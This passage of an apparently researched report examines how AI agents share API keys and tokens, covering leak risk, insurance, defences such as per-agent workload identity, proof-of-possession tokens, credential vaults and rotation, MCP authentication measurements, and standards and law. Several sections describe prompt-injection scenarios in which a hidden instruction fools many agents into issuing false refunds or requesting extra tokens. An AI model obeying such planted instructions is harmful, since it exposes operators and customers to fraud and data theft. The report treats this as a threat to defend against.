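A theft of keys may fall under an ordinary cyber policy instead. Leung and colleagues give the example of a theft of access tokens like the one at Drift. Such a theft could count as a cyber incident, a failure of an AI agent and an event that a general liability policy excludes, so the victim's insurers might dispute which of them should pay.

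Insurers are still deciding how to word their policies. Cyber insurers were adapting theirs to AI agents by August 2026 (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

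Several proposals would spread the largest losses more widely. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which lose money if a defined disaster occurs. But Leung and colleagues note that nobody has agreed on what event should trigger payment, because a provider's outage may not match its customers' losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that the US Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. Leung and colleagues expect simpler steps first, such as caps on an insurer's total payments for one event.

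### What nobody has measured

The value of q, the yearly probability that a key leaks from any one place that holds it, is unknown. Scans of public code count leaked keys but not all the places that hold keys, so they can't be used to calculate q. There is also no published figure for n, the number of agents that typically share a key.

Read and McCarthy's list includes twelve platform breaches. Twelve breaches a year would match v = 0.001 only if there were 12,000 such platforms, which seems unlikely. The true rate may therefore be much higher, although 2026 may have been an unusually bad year and not every breach exposed all the stored keys. It is unknown whether these platforms leak more often than their customers' own computers would.

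Nobody has measured ρ for agents either. For older systems, Böhme and Kataria estimated correlation from attacks on 35 decoy computers around the world and found that attack activity tended to rise and fall together across them. Their data covered attacks, not successful break-ins or losses. An insurer may not be able to supply the missing data from its own records. Böhme and colleagues cite a proof that in networks where a few members have most of the connections, a random sample of members is not enough to calculate the distribution of total losses.

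The times to detection come only from breaches that somebody eventually noticed, so the true average for D may be longer. Financial losses are just as uncertain. None of the AI insurance products that Leung and colleagues studied has published a record of how its claims developed over time. Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, reports Allianz Commercial's view that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses are hidden in cyber and liability policies.

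The retailer can at least find n by listing which agents use each key. This helps even if it doesn't know q, because halving the number of agents per key roughly halves the expected number of compromised agents, as long as leaks are rare and mostly independent.

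## Which designs keep one leak from reaching every agent?

If each agent has its own identity and uses tokens that expire quickly and work for only one service, a leak from one agent usually exposes little beyond that agent's access. These measures do not protect the system that issues the tokens or stores the keys. They also do not stop a hidden instruction that fools every agent running the same model, so operators also need to limit what agents can do. Many of the services agents use still rely on static keys, and about two in five live MCP servers in a 2026 measurement required no login.

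| Defence | Sharing it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Built-in credentials; one key used by many agents | The server that issues the identities |
| Tokens for one service and task | One key used by many agents | Harmful requests that the token permits |
| Tokens bound to a private key | One token used by many agents; tokens kept in one store | An intruder on the agent's machine |
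| Keys that a trusted component adds to requests | One key used by many agents | A break-in at that component |
| Limits on spending and actions | All four kinds, including shared model weights | Harm that stays below the limits |
| Leak scanning and rotation | Every kind except shared model weights | Thefts that nobody notices |

### A separate identity for each agent

A workload identity belongs to a running program, which proves that identity with certificates or tokens that usually expire within hours. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. A program gets its identity based on where and how it runs, so nobody has to put a key in its settings.

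Suppose the retailer runs its 1,000 agents on Amazon's cloud under Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs on many machines. Following SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, agent 417 would get its identity like this:

1. The retailer registers the agent with a central SPIRE server. The entry contains the agent's name and the properties a program must have to receive that name, such as the Kubernetes account it runs under.
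2. A SPIRE helper program starts on each machine. It sends the server an identity document that Amazon issued to the machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
3. The server gives the helper an identity of its own, along with the entries for agents that may run on that machine.
4. Agent 417 starts and requests its identity from the helper, without presenting a password. The helper finds out from the operating system and Kubernetes which program is calling.
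5. If the program's properties match the entry, the helper returns a certificate or signed token with the agent's name.

By default, the certificate lasts one hour and the signed token five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that another program on the same machine cannot get agent 417's identity just by requesting it, because that program's properties would not match.

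The agent can then exchange the signed token for access to a model. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* describes how OpenAI checks who signed the token, whether it was meant for OpenAI and whether the customer has approved the name in it. OpenAI then returns an access token that never outlasts the signed token. Anthropic's access tokens last an hour by default, but no longer than twice the remaining life of the signed token, according to its *Workload Identity Federation*. A fresh five-minute signed token therefore gives at most five minutes of access at OpenAI and ten at Anthropic, so a thief who finds the resulting access token in a log the next day cannot use it.

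This replaces both a password built into every copy and a live key that many agents share, but agents can still end up sharing an identity if it is set up carelessly. *SoulAuth* (2026) notes that the standards assign an identity to a workload, which may have many running instances. If all 1,000 agents run under one Kubernetes account, they match the same entry and get the same name. The retailer then cannot tell them apart in its logs or shut out just one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a separate account for every agent.

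Customers can make the same mistake at the model provider. OpenAI lets them approve a whole group of names and connect them all to one account, but it advises approving exact names for programs with important permissions.

An intruder who stays on the agent's machine can keep requesting new tokens, and one who took over the SPIRE server could issue identities for the whole fleet. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) stresses that SPIFFE only establishes who is calling. Other software has to decide what the caller may do.

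Phone apps need a different method because they run on the customer's device. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes one for iPhone, iPad and Mac apps. Each genuine installation of a registered app receives its own short-lived token, so the developer no longer has to put a key in the app. The maker of a talking toy would need something similar.

### Tokens for one service and one task

OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to an account. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) adds a way to exchange one token for another. An operator can use this to get a token with fewer permissions.

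Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent about a broken kettle. The retailer's gateway sends the token from the customer's login to the authorisation server and requests a new one that can only be used to read orders from the order database. The new token can name both the customer and the agent, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends. If a hidden instruction then makes the agent request another customer's orders, the database can refuse. This works only if the database checks which customer the token names. DJI's servers failed to make this kind of check for its robot vacuums.

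A related OAuth feature, the resource indicator, lets an agent state which server it wants a token for. The authorisation server writes this into the token, and other servers refuse the token. In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) began requiring agents' client software to use resource indicators, to keep malicious servers from obtaining usable tokens. Suppose the retailer's agents use an outside parcel-tracking server whose owner is dishonest. The owner sees the token sent with each request but cannot use it at the order database.

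How much damage a leaked token can do depends on how narrow its access is. If all 1,000 agents share one token that can only read orders, a thief can't issue refunds but can still read every customer's orders. If each conversation had its own token, limited to that customer's orders, a stolen token would expose only one customer.

In *RFC 9449*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues write that restricting tokens to one recipient has proved "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". They propose tying tokens to their rightful user instead.

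### Tokens that a thief cannot use alone

Fett and colleagues' standard is called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP. It ties a token to a private key that stays with the agent:

1. The agent creates a private key and a matching public key. It requests a token and includes a proof signed with the private key.
2. The authorisation server issues a token tied to the public key.
3. The agent sends a new signed proof with every request that uses the token. The proof covers the address and type of the request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
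4. The receiving service checks the signature and these details, and refuses the request if any of them is wrong.

A thief who finds the token and one proof in a log still cannot make a proof for a different address. The thief could replay the recorded proof at the same address for a short time, unless the service tracks each proof's unique number and rejects repeats.

Mutual TLS does much the same at the connection level. The agent and the service both present certificates when they open an encrypted connection, and the service accepts the token only from the holder of the right certificate. A SPIRE certificate can serve this purpose.

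Both methods protect a token that leaks from a log or a store, as long as the private key does not leak with it. If the retailer starts all 1,000 agents from an image that contains one private key, a thief with a copy of the image has the key for all of them. Each agent should therefore create its own key when it starts.

An intruder who can run code inside the agent can also make it sign requests. Fett and colleagues, discussing the same problem in web browsers, see no feasible defence at this level except keeping such code out. The intruder could also prepare proofs with future times and copy them out of the agent. A service can prevent this by requiring an unpredictable value in each proof.

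The social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorised request, according to WorkOS, a company that sells login software. But the tokens that Anthropic issues in exchange for a workload identity are still bearer tokens, which lack this protection.

### Keys that never reach the agent

An agent can use a key without holding it. The agent names a connection, such as "GitHub", and a trusted component outside the agent adds the key to the request. Kenney and colleagues tested this design. It blocks the first two of their five stages of a leak, because a key that never enters the conversation or the agent's settings cannot spread from there. But the agent can still misuse the connection, and an attacker could steal a long-lived key from the component itself.

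All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the product they tested, Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in their own account, each with one connection. The first used FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the second used GitHub. Test code in the product's isolated environment looked for the key in its environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in its own outgoing requests. It also called services that send back whatever they receive, to see whether the key went to the wrong place.

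All 16 security checks gave the expected result. GitHub accepted a request and recognised the account, even though the test code supplied no key. The other services received no key, and OpenAI's service rejected the requests because they contained no login. The code also could not reach the internal addresses where programs on Amazon's and Google's clouds can normally get credentials.

FRED rejected the request because the component put the key in a header instead of the web address. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from whether connections worked, so the failed connection does not lower the score of 16 out of 16. It does make the first experiment less informative, because only the GitHub experiment shows a key working at the right service while staying out of the test code's reach.

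Sixteen hand-picked checks also cannot show how often the design fails, as Kenney and colleagues acknowledge. Even if they had picked the checks at random, 16 passes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%, at 95% confidence. They did not test what happens if a destination redirects the request or is compromised. They also did not verify how the product encrypts keys or keeps customers apart, which matters a great deal for a store that many companies use.

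They also scored eight threats with and without the product by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The scores are their own judgements, not measurements.

| Threat | Without the product | With the product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through outside text | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Key found where the agent runs | 20 | 4 |
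| Connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

The score for excessive permissions barely falls because hiding a key does not change what the key allows. Kenney and colleagues say that excessive permissions and prompt injection change least, but in their own scores prompt injection falls by 13 points and misconfiguration by only three. Prompt injection is still a serious concern because its remaining score is the second highest.

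The design helps most where many agents use one live key. The retailer's database key would exist in one protected place instead of 1,000, and a hidden instruction could no longer make an agent print it.

### Limits on spending and separation between customers

A spending limit works much better when each agent has its own key. Suppose each of the retailer's 1,000 agents normally uses $5 of model access a day, and the retailer sets daily limits at twice normal use. With separate keys, the limit is $10 per key, and a thief with one key can spend about $5 a day before that agent stops working. With one shared key, the limit has to be $10,000. The thief can then spend about $5,000 a day, and every agent stops when the key reaches the limit.

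At Anthropic, tokens issued for workload identities are subject to the rate limits of a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account. If a retailer put every agent in one workspace, the agents would share those limits even though each had its own identity.

Few MCP servers seem to limit request rates. Bloomberry, which collects data on software companies, found in early 2026 that only 2.4% of the servers it scanned did so. A brief scan may miss limits that apply only under heavy use.

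Suppliers that run agents for several companies can also separate their customers' keys by encrypting each customer's keys differently and giving the programs that serve one customer no access to the others' keys. At Railway, a credential meant for finishing builds also let an attacker read other customers' build records. If it had worked for only one customer, the theft would have been much smaller. Separation addresses the danger of keeping many keys in one store, but it fails if one staff login or server can unlock everything.

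### Finding leaks and replacing keys

A leak scanner looks for text in the format of a key. If it finds one in public code, it can notify the service that issued the key, and the service can cancel the key without waiting for its owner. Scanning would not help with a theft from a private store. Zimmermann also found working credentials on Gitee, which shows that many publicly leaked keys still go uncancelled.

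Hartman proposes detecting secret thefts by placing fake keys next to an agent's real credentials. No honest program has a reason to use a fake key, so any attempt to use one automatically cancels everything that agent holds. Giving each agent separate keys also limits the disruption from a mistaken cancellation, which would stop one agent instead of 1,000.

When a real key leaks, the operator has to replace it without stopping the agents. A practised rotation involves the following steps:

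1. List every program that uses the key.
2. Create a new key while the old one still works.
3. Deliver the new key and confirm that each program is using it.
4. Cancel the old key and check that the service now rejects it.
5. Look for other credentials that the thief could have reached from the same place.

Zeabur's first rotation missed credentials that attackers used in October. The retailer could practise rotating credentials for one group of agents every few months to find forgotten copies before an emergency.

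Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for software developers, has published a timeline of an emergency key rotation. In November 2025 the Shai-Hulud malware infected one of its engineers' computers. Two days later, while examining files from the computer, the engineer found a private key for the company's GitHub app in the trash folder. The app could read and change code in customers' repositories, although a thief would also have needed an identification number for each customer. Trigger.dev had a new key in production 85 minutes after the discovery, but by then the old one had been at risk for about 48 hours, mostly because the company didn't know it was on the computer. Trigger.dev found no sign that anyone had used the old key, but could not rule it out.

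Short-lived credentials also caused a problem for Trigger.dev, which could not cancel the engineer's active sessions on Amazon's cloud. Instead, about an hour after noticing the attack, it blocked the actions those sessions could take. It has since replaced its long-lived keys for publishing software with short-lived tokens.

### The central store as a target

Attackers have good reason to look for stores that hold many keys. Hartman describes a March 2026 attack that compromised LiteLLM and collected cloud credentials, AI keys and database passwords. The attack affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

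A store that issues only temporary credentials can still issue them to an attacker. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an intrusion through Qubole, a data-processing service whose customers had set up their Amazon accounts so that Qubole could request temporary access. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an attacker used credentials from Qubole's account to make such requests and copied data from several customers. Every access request that Morrow and colleagues attributed to the attacker succeeded. The temporary credentials expired, but the attacker could keep requesting new ones.

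In most of the affected environments, only the attacker used Qubole's access that month. Customers had apparently stopped using the connection without removing it, so deleting old permissions would have protected many of them with little effort.

In a draft submitted to the IETF, Hartman proposes a credential broker with two parts. One part decides whether to allow a request and holds no credentials. The other holds the credentials but acts only on signed approvals from the first. For example, an agent that needs to read performance data gets a token for that one purpose, valid for 60 seconds. The broker grants routine requests automatically, while the riskiest ones need immediate approval from a person.

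The division helps, but perhaps less than Hartman suggests. A thief who copies a long-lived key from the second part can use it directly with the service that accepts it, without approval. An attacker who controls the first part and one agent could approve that agent's requests for anything the broker can supply. It would be safer to give each group of agents its own broker, holding only narrow credentials.

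If the retailer split its 1,000 keys evenly among ten independent key stores, a break-in at one would expose 100 agents. If each store were as likely to leak as the original single store, the expected yearly loss would stay the same, but losing the whole fleet at once would become much less likely. The stores would have to be secured separately, because a shared administrator password could give an attacker access to all ten.

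### An agent without a secret can still do harm

An attacker who tricks the retailer's agent into paying a false refund does not need to see a key. Hartman writes that someone who takes over an agent halfway through a task gets only one token, because the others do not exist yet. But the attacker could make the agent request the others, and to stop this the broker would have to recognise that the requests did not fit the task.

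One design checks every action outside the model. Kenney and colleagues recommend fixed rules on which service, operation and data an agent may use, and human approval for actions such as transfers and deletions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) checks each tool call this way. In its tests, software that looks for harmful content caught only half of the attacks, because the rest read like ordinary requests. A polite refund request can name the wrong bank account, so a rule that refunds go only to the original payment card works better than a filter for suspicious language.

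This is also the main protection when agents share the same model weights. If one hidden instruction fools 600 of the retailer's 1,000 agents, and a rule caps each refund at $20, the retailer loses at most $12,000 if each fooled agent issues one refund. But each refund would look normal on its own, so the retailer would need a second limit, on total refunds across the fleet, to notice that hundreds of agents were doing the same unusual thing.

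Rules and human approval suit payments, where the retailer can state exactly what is allowed, better than open-ended work. An agent that writes to customers needs freedom in what it says, so rules cannot cover every message, and a person who has to approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

### Effort and services that accept only static keys

Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in their live systems, according to *AIP* (2026), but these companies have large engineering teams. The same paper objects that SPIRE needs dedicated infrastructure, including servers to register programs and issue certificates. The consultancy Encryption Consulting warns that if SPIRE fails for long enough, programs that depend on it can no longer log in to one another. A small company could reasonably decide that this risk outweighs the benefit.

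The shop may not need SPIRE, though. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already give identities to programs on their clouds, and Anthropic accepts those identities in exchange for model access. Anthropic made this generally available in June 2026 and offers a guided set-up, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). The shop would still have to create a separate identity for each agent, but its cloud provider could do most of the issuing.

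SPIFFE is harder to use for agents that work across several companies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that it depends on knowing and controlling the machines where a program runs. A courier company cannot inspect the retailer's machines, so it would have to trust the identities that the retailer issues. OpenAI and Anthropic already accept identities that their customers issue, but every other service would have to add support for this.

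If a service accepts only a static key, the retailer can keep the key in a secret store that agents log in to with their own short-lived identities. The key is still a single point of failure, but it exists in fewer places.

Some products issue short-lived tokens but still depend on a static secret. In WSO2's *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, an agent gets short-lived access to Claude without an Anthropic API key, but it first has to log in to WSO2's identity software with an agent ID and a secret. If the retailer copied that ID and secret to all 1,000 agents, one leak would again expose them all.

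Old keys can also remain in use after a company migrates to workload identity. If Anthropic's software finds both an API key and a workload identity in a program's environment, it uses the API key. Anthropic therefore tells customers to check which credential is active, remove the key from every program and then delete it in their account. A company that skips the last two steps could believe it had switched while its agents still used the shared key.

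### How widely services use these defences

The best figures are for MCP servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible servers, then contacted them and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% relied on static keys or tokens, and 30.45% used OAuth.

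MCP makes authorisation optional, so a server without a login can still comply with the protocol. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one was an internal customer database with more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

A server can use OAuth and still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Of the servers tested, 96.6% had flaws in how they register new client programs. For example, an attacker could register a program, trick a user into approving its request, and have the server send the program the code that grants access.

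These 119 servers are not representative. The researchers could test only servers that allowed automatic registration, and they excluded 316 because of strict company access controls, so better-protected servers were probably more likely to be left out. The registration flaws also typically expose one user at a time, since the attacker has to trick each one. They endanger a fleet when many agents act through the tricked user's account.

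Other measurements found less use of OAuth, but they covered different software. In 2025 the security company Astrix studied MCP servers whose code was on GitHub and found that 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. *Securing agentic AI* (Leung, 2025), from the identity company Okta, reported that of the Microsoft Copilot security plugins Okta analysed, 75% used static keys, 20% passwords and 5% OAuth. Both companies sell products for managing such access. Comparing these figures with Zhou and colleagues' results cannot show how fast OAuth is spreading, because code on GitHub includes many projects that nobody runs as a public service.

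Hosting platforms may have more influence than individual developers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no servers without a login among those hosted by Smithery, whose gateway requires one by default. Of the servers hosted elsewhere, 35% had no login, though that was just seven servers, which implies a sample of only about 20. A safe default, like LiteLLM's random master keys, protects even operators who never read the security advice. But relying on one platform also means that a single leak can reach many servers, as when Smithery exposed a token that controlled thousands of them.

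MCP has also made it easier for agents to log in under their own identities. It can now identify an agent's software by a web address that the agent's side controls, and an extension lets an agent hold its own credentials, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). None of these measurements shows how many operators give each agent a separate identity, bind tokens to private keys or rehearse rotation. A server that uses OAuth may still receive the same token from 1,000 agents, and an outside scan cannot detect this.

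## What do standards and laws require of agents, and what could they add?

None of the main standards and laws that bear on AI agents in late 2026 expressly forbids an operator from running 1,000 agents on one key. Several advise against it, but nearly all of that advice is voluntary, and the binding laws describe security in general terms. The rules for connected devices could fill part of the gap. They would need adapting, because a device password mostly lets people log in to the device, whereas an agent's keys mostly let the agent log in to other services.

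### What NIST has published

NIST, the US standards agency, has done the most public work on agent credentials, and so far it has produced questions and advice. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments in January. NIST followed it with a wider programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, on 17 February, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

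The work closest to shared secrets comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds working examples from commercial products. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how operators should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task. They also list standards that might help, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM (for creating and removing accounts across many systems at once).

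The planned result is a voluntary practice guide. It would start with agents that work inside companies, for example on office tasks, security or software development. Booth and colleagues left public-facing agents for possible later work, so the first version might not cover the retailer's customer-service agents.

Progress has been slow. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk in November that calls the demonstration project "planned". NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still calls it a "potential" project and invites comments. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use in place of AI.)

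NIST's plainest statement on credential sharing is in a staff blog post of 27 August 2026. *Back to the Future* calls the practice "a bad idea in all contexts" and recommends that every agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also criticises static API keys. A follow-up post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October. Between the two posts, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, which cover human users as well as software.

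Another NIST project could have more force, because federal agencies have to protect their systems with controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes one adaptation of the catalogue, or "overlay", for single agents and another for groups of agents. So far NIST has released an outline only for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. However, the general catalogue already tells agencies to change default credentials before first use, so an agency that ran a gateway on the example key from a set-up guide would be breaking an existing rule.

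### Advice from industry and other governments

Other groups largely agree with NIST's staff. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025) that agents which act on their own need their own credentials, permissions and audit trails. In a reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) compared letting an agent use an employee's login to giving another person the password, because the logs then don't show whether the agent or the employee acted.

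The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes a unique, short-lived identity for each agent. Spruce Systems (2026), which makes identity software, told NIST that every agent must have a unique identifier within the environment where it runs. The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies recommend treating each agent as a distinct identity with narrow permissions. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (January 2026) also recommends identities that an organisation can trace to somebody responsible.

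The relevant IETF texts are mostly drafts. Kasselman and colleagues reject static API keys for agent identity in a draft that a working group has adopted, but adoption only means the group will develop the text further. Internet drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. Even a finished IETF standard binds only those who choose to follow it or whose contracts require it.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has one list for MCP and another for agents. According to Kenney and colleagues, the first entry in the MCP list is mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets. It includes hardcoded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets left in a model's memory or in protocol logs. The list for agents includes the abuse of identities and privileges. These lists help developers see what can go wrong, but they are hard to audit against because they set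 no limit on how many agents may use a key or how long it may last.

### What European law covers

ETSI's EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. It requires developers and operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs, which would make a shared key less dangerous. It has no counterpart to the ban on universal default passwords in ETSI's device standard. Following EN 304 223 is voluntary, but a government could turn parts of it into law, as the UK did with the device standard.

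Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It lists attacks such as poisoned training data but does not mention keys. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, so it would normally not cover an agent that answers product questions. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems.

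The Cyber Resilience Act is broader because it covers software as well as devices. From December 2027, its duties on secure defaults and unauthorised access will apply to a company that sells an agent program for customers to install. A regulator could reasonably find that a gateway with a published administrator key breaches both duties. The case against an operator that copies its own key to 1,000 instances is weaker, because the Act regulates what a manufacturer sells, not how a customer sets it up.

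The Act also leaves out much of the agent business. It generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only over the internet, unless a product needs that service to work. It also exempts free software that nobody monetises. Many of the hosting platforms that lost customers' keys in October 2026 mainly sell a service, and many agent add-ons are free.

### Voluntary promises and general duties

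In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, under the voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September. The standards could cover agents' credentials, since audits normally check controls over who may use which system. But they would apply only to these six companies, and most of the leaks of keys in 2026 happened at small hosting platforms.

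Regulators can still use general duties of care to act against a company over a shared key after something has gone wrong. In 2014 an intruder used a key that an Uber engineer had posted on GitHub to reach the names and licence numbers of more than 100,000 drivers. In its later complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission objected that Uber had let all its programs and engineers use a single Amazon key with full administrative powers. The Commission alleged that Uber had misled people about its security, and Uber settled, so no court ruled that sharing a key is unlawful in itself. An operator that promises its customers strong security but runs every agent on one key could face the same complaint.

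| Text | Position on shared secrets | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NCCoE concept paper | Silent; asks how to manage keys | Nobody |
| NIST staff post | Advises against | Nobody |
| NIST overlays for agents | No draft yet | Would apply to federal agencies |
| IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues | Advises against static keys | Nobody |
| OpenID Foundation's paper | Advises separate credentials | Nobody |
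| OWASP's lists | Warn of hardcoded and long-lived secrets | Nobody |
| CISA and partner agencies | Advise separate identities | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework | Advises traceable identities | Nobody |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Silent; limits permissions | Those who choose to follow it |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Silent | Providers of high-risk systems |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Silent; requires secure defaults | Manufacturers, from December 2027 |
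| White House accord | Standards not yet due | The companies that signed |

### Six rules carried over from devices

Device rules work best where an inspector can check them, so a rule for agents needs a test with a clear result. The tests below are inferences from the device rules and the incidents of 2025 and 2026, and none of the texts above requires them. Some of the rules have already been proposed for agents.

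| Rule | Closest device rule | Standing for agents |
|---|---|---|
| No universal default key | Ban on universal default passwords | Inference |
| Refusal to start with an example key | Forced password change by first use | Inference, though LiteLLM already does it |
| Secrets unique to each instance | EU standard's rule on preinstalled keys | Existing proposal for each agent; inference for each instance |
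| Stated maximum token life | UK duty to publish the update period | Short lives are an existing proposal; the duty to state a maximum is an inference |
| Proof of rotation within a set time | None | Testing rotation is an existing proposal; the deadline is an inference |
| Notice to customers | EU duty to report exploited flaws | Inference for stored keys |

### Default and example keys

A ban on universal default keys would apply to anything an agent's operator downloads, such as a gateway, a container image or a skill. To test a gateway, an auditor could install it on two clean machines, following the maker's guide exactly, and try each installation's key on the other. The gateway fails if a key works on both. The auditor should also send a request with no key, because most of the open gateways that Wiz found had no master key.

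Skills and images often have no login of their own, so the auditor would instead search them for working credentials, with the author's permission to test any they find. A skill that contains its author's login cookies would fail the audit.

The second rule covers keys that operators copy from a guide. An auditor would collect every sample key from the maker's current and past instructions, then try to start the software with each one and with no key. The software would pass if it does not start in any of these tests. LiteLLM's current version is designed to behave this way, which suggests that the rule takes little work to meet.

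A list of forbidden keys has gaps, though. Laradock packages LiteLLM with its own fixed key, and LiteLLM's developers can block that key only if they know about it. Having the installer generate a long random key is safer, because then nobody has a reason to copy one.

Refusing to start can also backfire on existing installations. If a company's gateway already uses the example key, an upgrade that makes the gateway refuse to start will stop all the company's agents at once. Other companies that hear of this may put off the upgrade and stay vulnerable. The maker could announce the change in advance, or let the old key work for a few weeks but only for connections from the same machine.

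### A separate secret for each instance

Almost every group that has advised on agents wants each agent to have its own identity, but "each agent" is ambiguous. The retailer could call its 1,000 copies one agent, give them one identity, and argue that it had followed the advice. The rule limits the damage from a leak only if it applies to each running instance, or at least to each small group of instances.

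An auditor could ask for a fingerprint of every instance's long-lived secret, a scrambled value that shows whether two secrets match without revealing them. Checking the whole fleet matters because a sample can miss secrets shared by only a few agents. If the retailer's agents shared keys in pairs, a random sample of 20 would include a matching pair only about 18% of the time, compared with about 84% if they shared keys in groups of ten. Device inspectors have to rely on samples because they can't collect every camera a maker has sold, but software can compare 1,000 fingerprints in a moment.

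Fingerprints are not enough where agents use short-lived tokens, because 1,000 different tokens can all carry the same identity. The auditor should therefore also cancel one agent's identity and check that it loses access while the other 999 keep working.

This rule burdens very small operators. Someone who runs three agents on a laptop gains little from giving each its own identity, because malware on the laptop could probably steal all three. A regulator could exempt small fleets or agents that can only read public information.

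### How long tokens last and how fast keys change

NIST's staff write in a post that credentials should be as short-lived as the agents that use them. If an agent runs for five minutes on a key valid for a year, the key lasts about 100,000 times as long as the agent. The post gives no maximum lifetime for credentials, and no single limit would suit both a five-minute task and an agent that works through the night.

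A standard or law could require companies that issue tokens to publish the longest time a token can work, including any renewal through a refresh token, without setting that limit itself. An auditor would then get a token and use it shortly before the limit and again shortly after, when the request should fail.

The issuer would choose the period, as under the UK's rule on security updates, so it could state a maximum of ten years or say that its keys never expire. The statement would at least let the retailer compare suppliers and let an insurer charge more for the worse ones. A law could also cap the lifetime of tokens that can move money or change software.

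The rotation rule would require a company to show that it can replace all its keys within a set time. Kenney and colleagues recommend recording an owner, an expiry date and a replacement path for each connection, and testing cancellation and emergency replacement. They set no deadline, and they did not measure how quickly keys can be replaced in the product they evaluated.

The auditor would start a timed test without warning. The operator would pass if every old key stopped working before the deadline while the agents kept running. The auditor should get the list of keys from the services that issued them, not the operator. A test based on Zeabur's own list in August 2026 would have missed the keys that attackers used in October.

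A 24-hour deadline seems achievable. Trigger.dev was using a replacement for one important key within 85 minutes of finding the original exposed. A company with 1,000 keys would need to automate the work, because an engineer who spent ten minutes on each key could replace only 144 in a day, even working around the clock. Replacing keys within a day would have been fast enough to prevent the heavy misuse that Wiz traced, but not to stop a thief who copies a database within the first hour.

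### Telling customers

Customers of a hosting platform can cancel their stolen keys only if they know about the theft. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and must also inform affected users. However, a platform that sells only a service may not count as a manufacturer. Data protection law can also require notice, but it covers only personal data, and a key to an AI model may not qualify.

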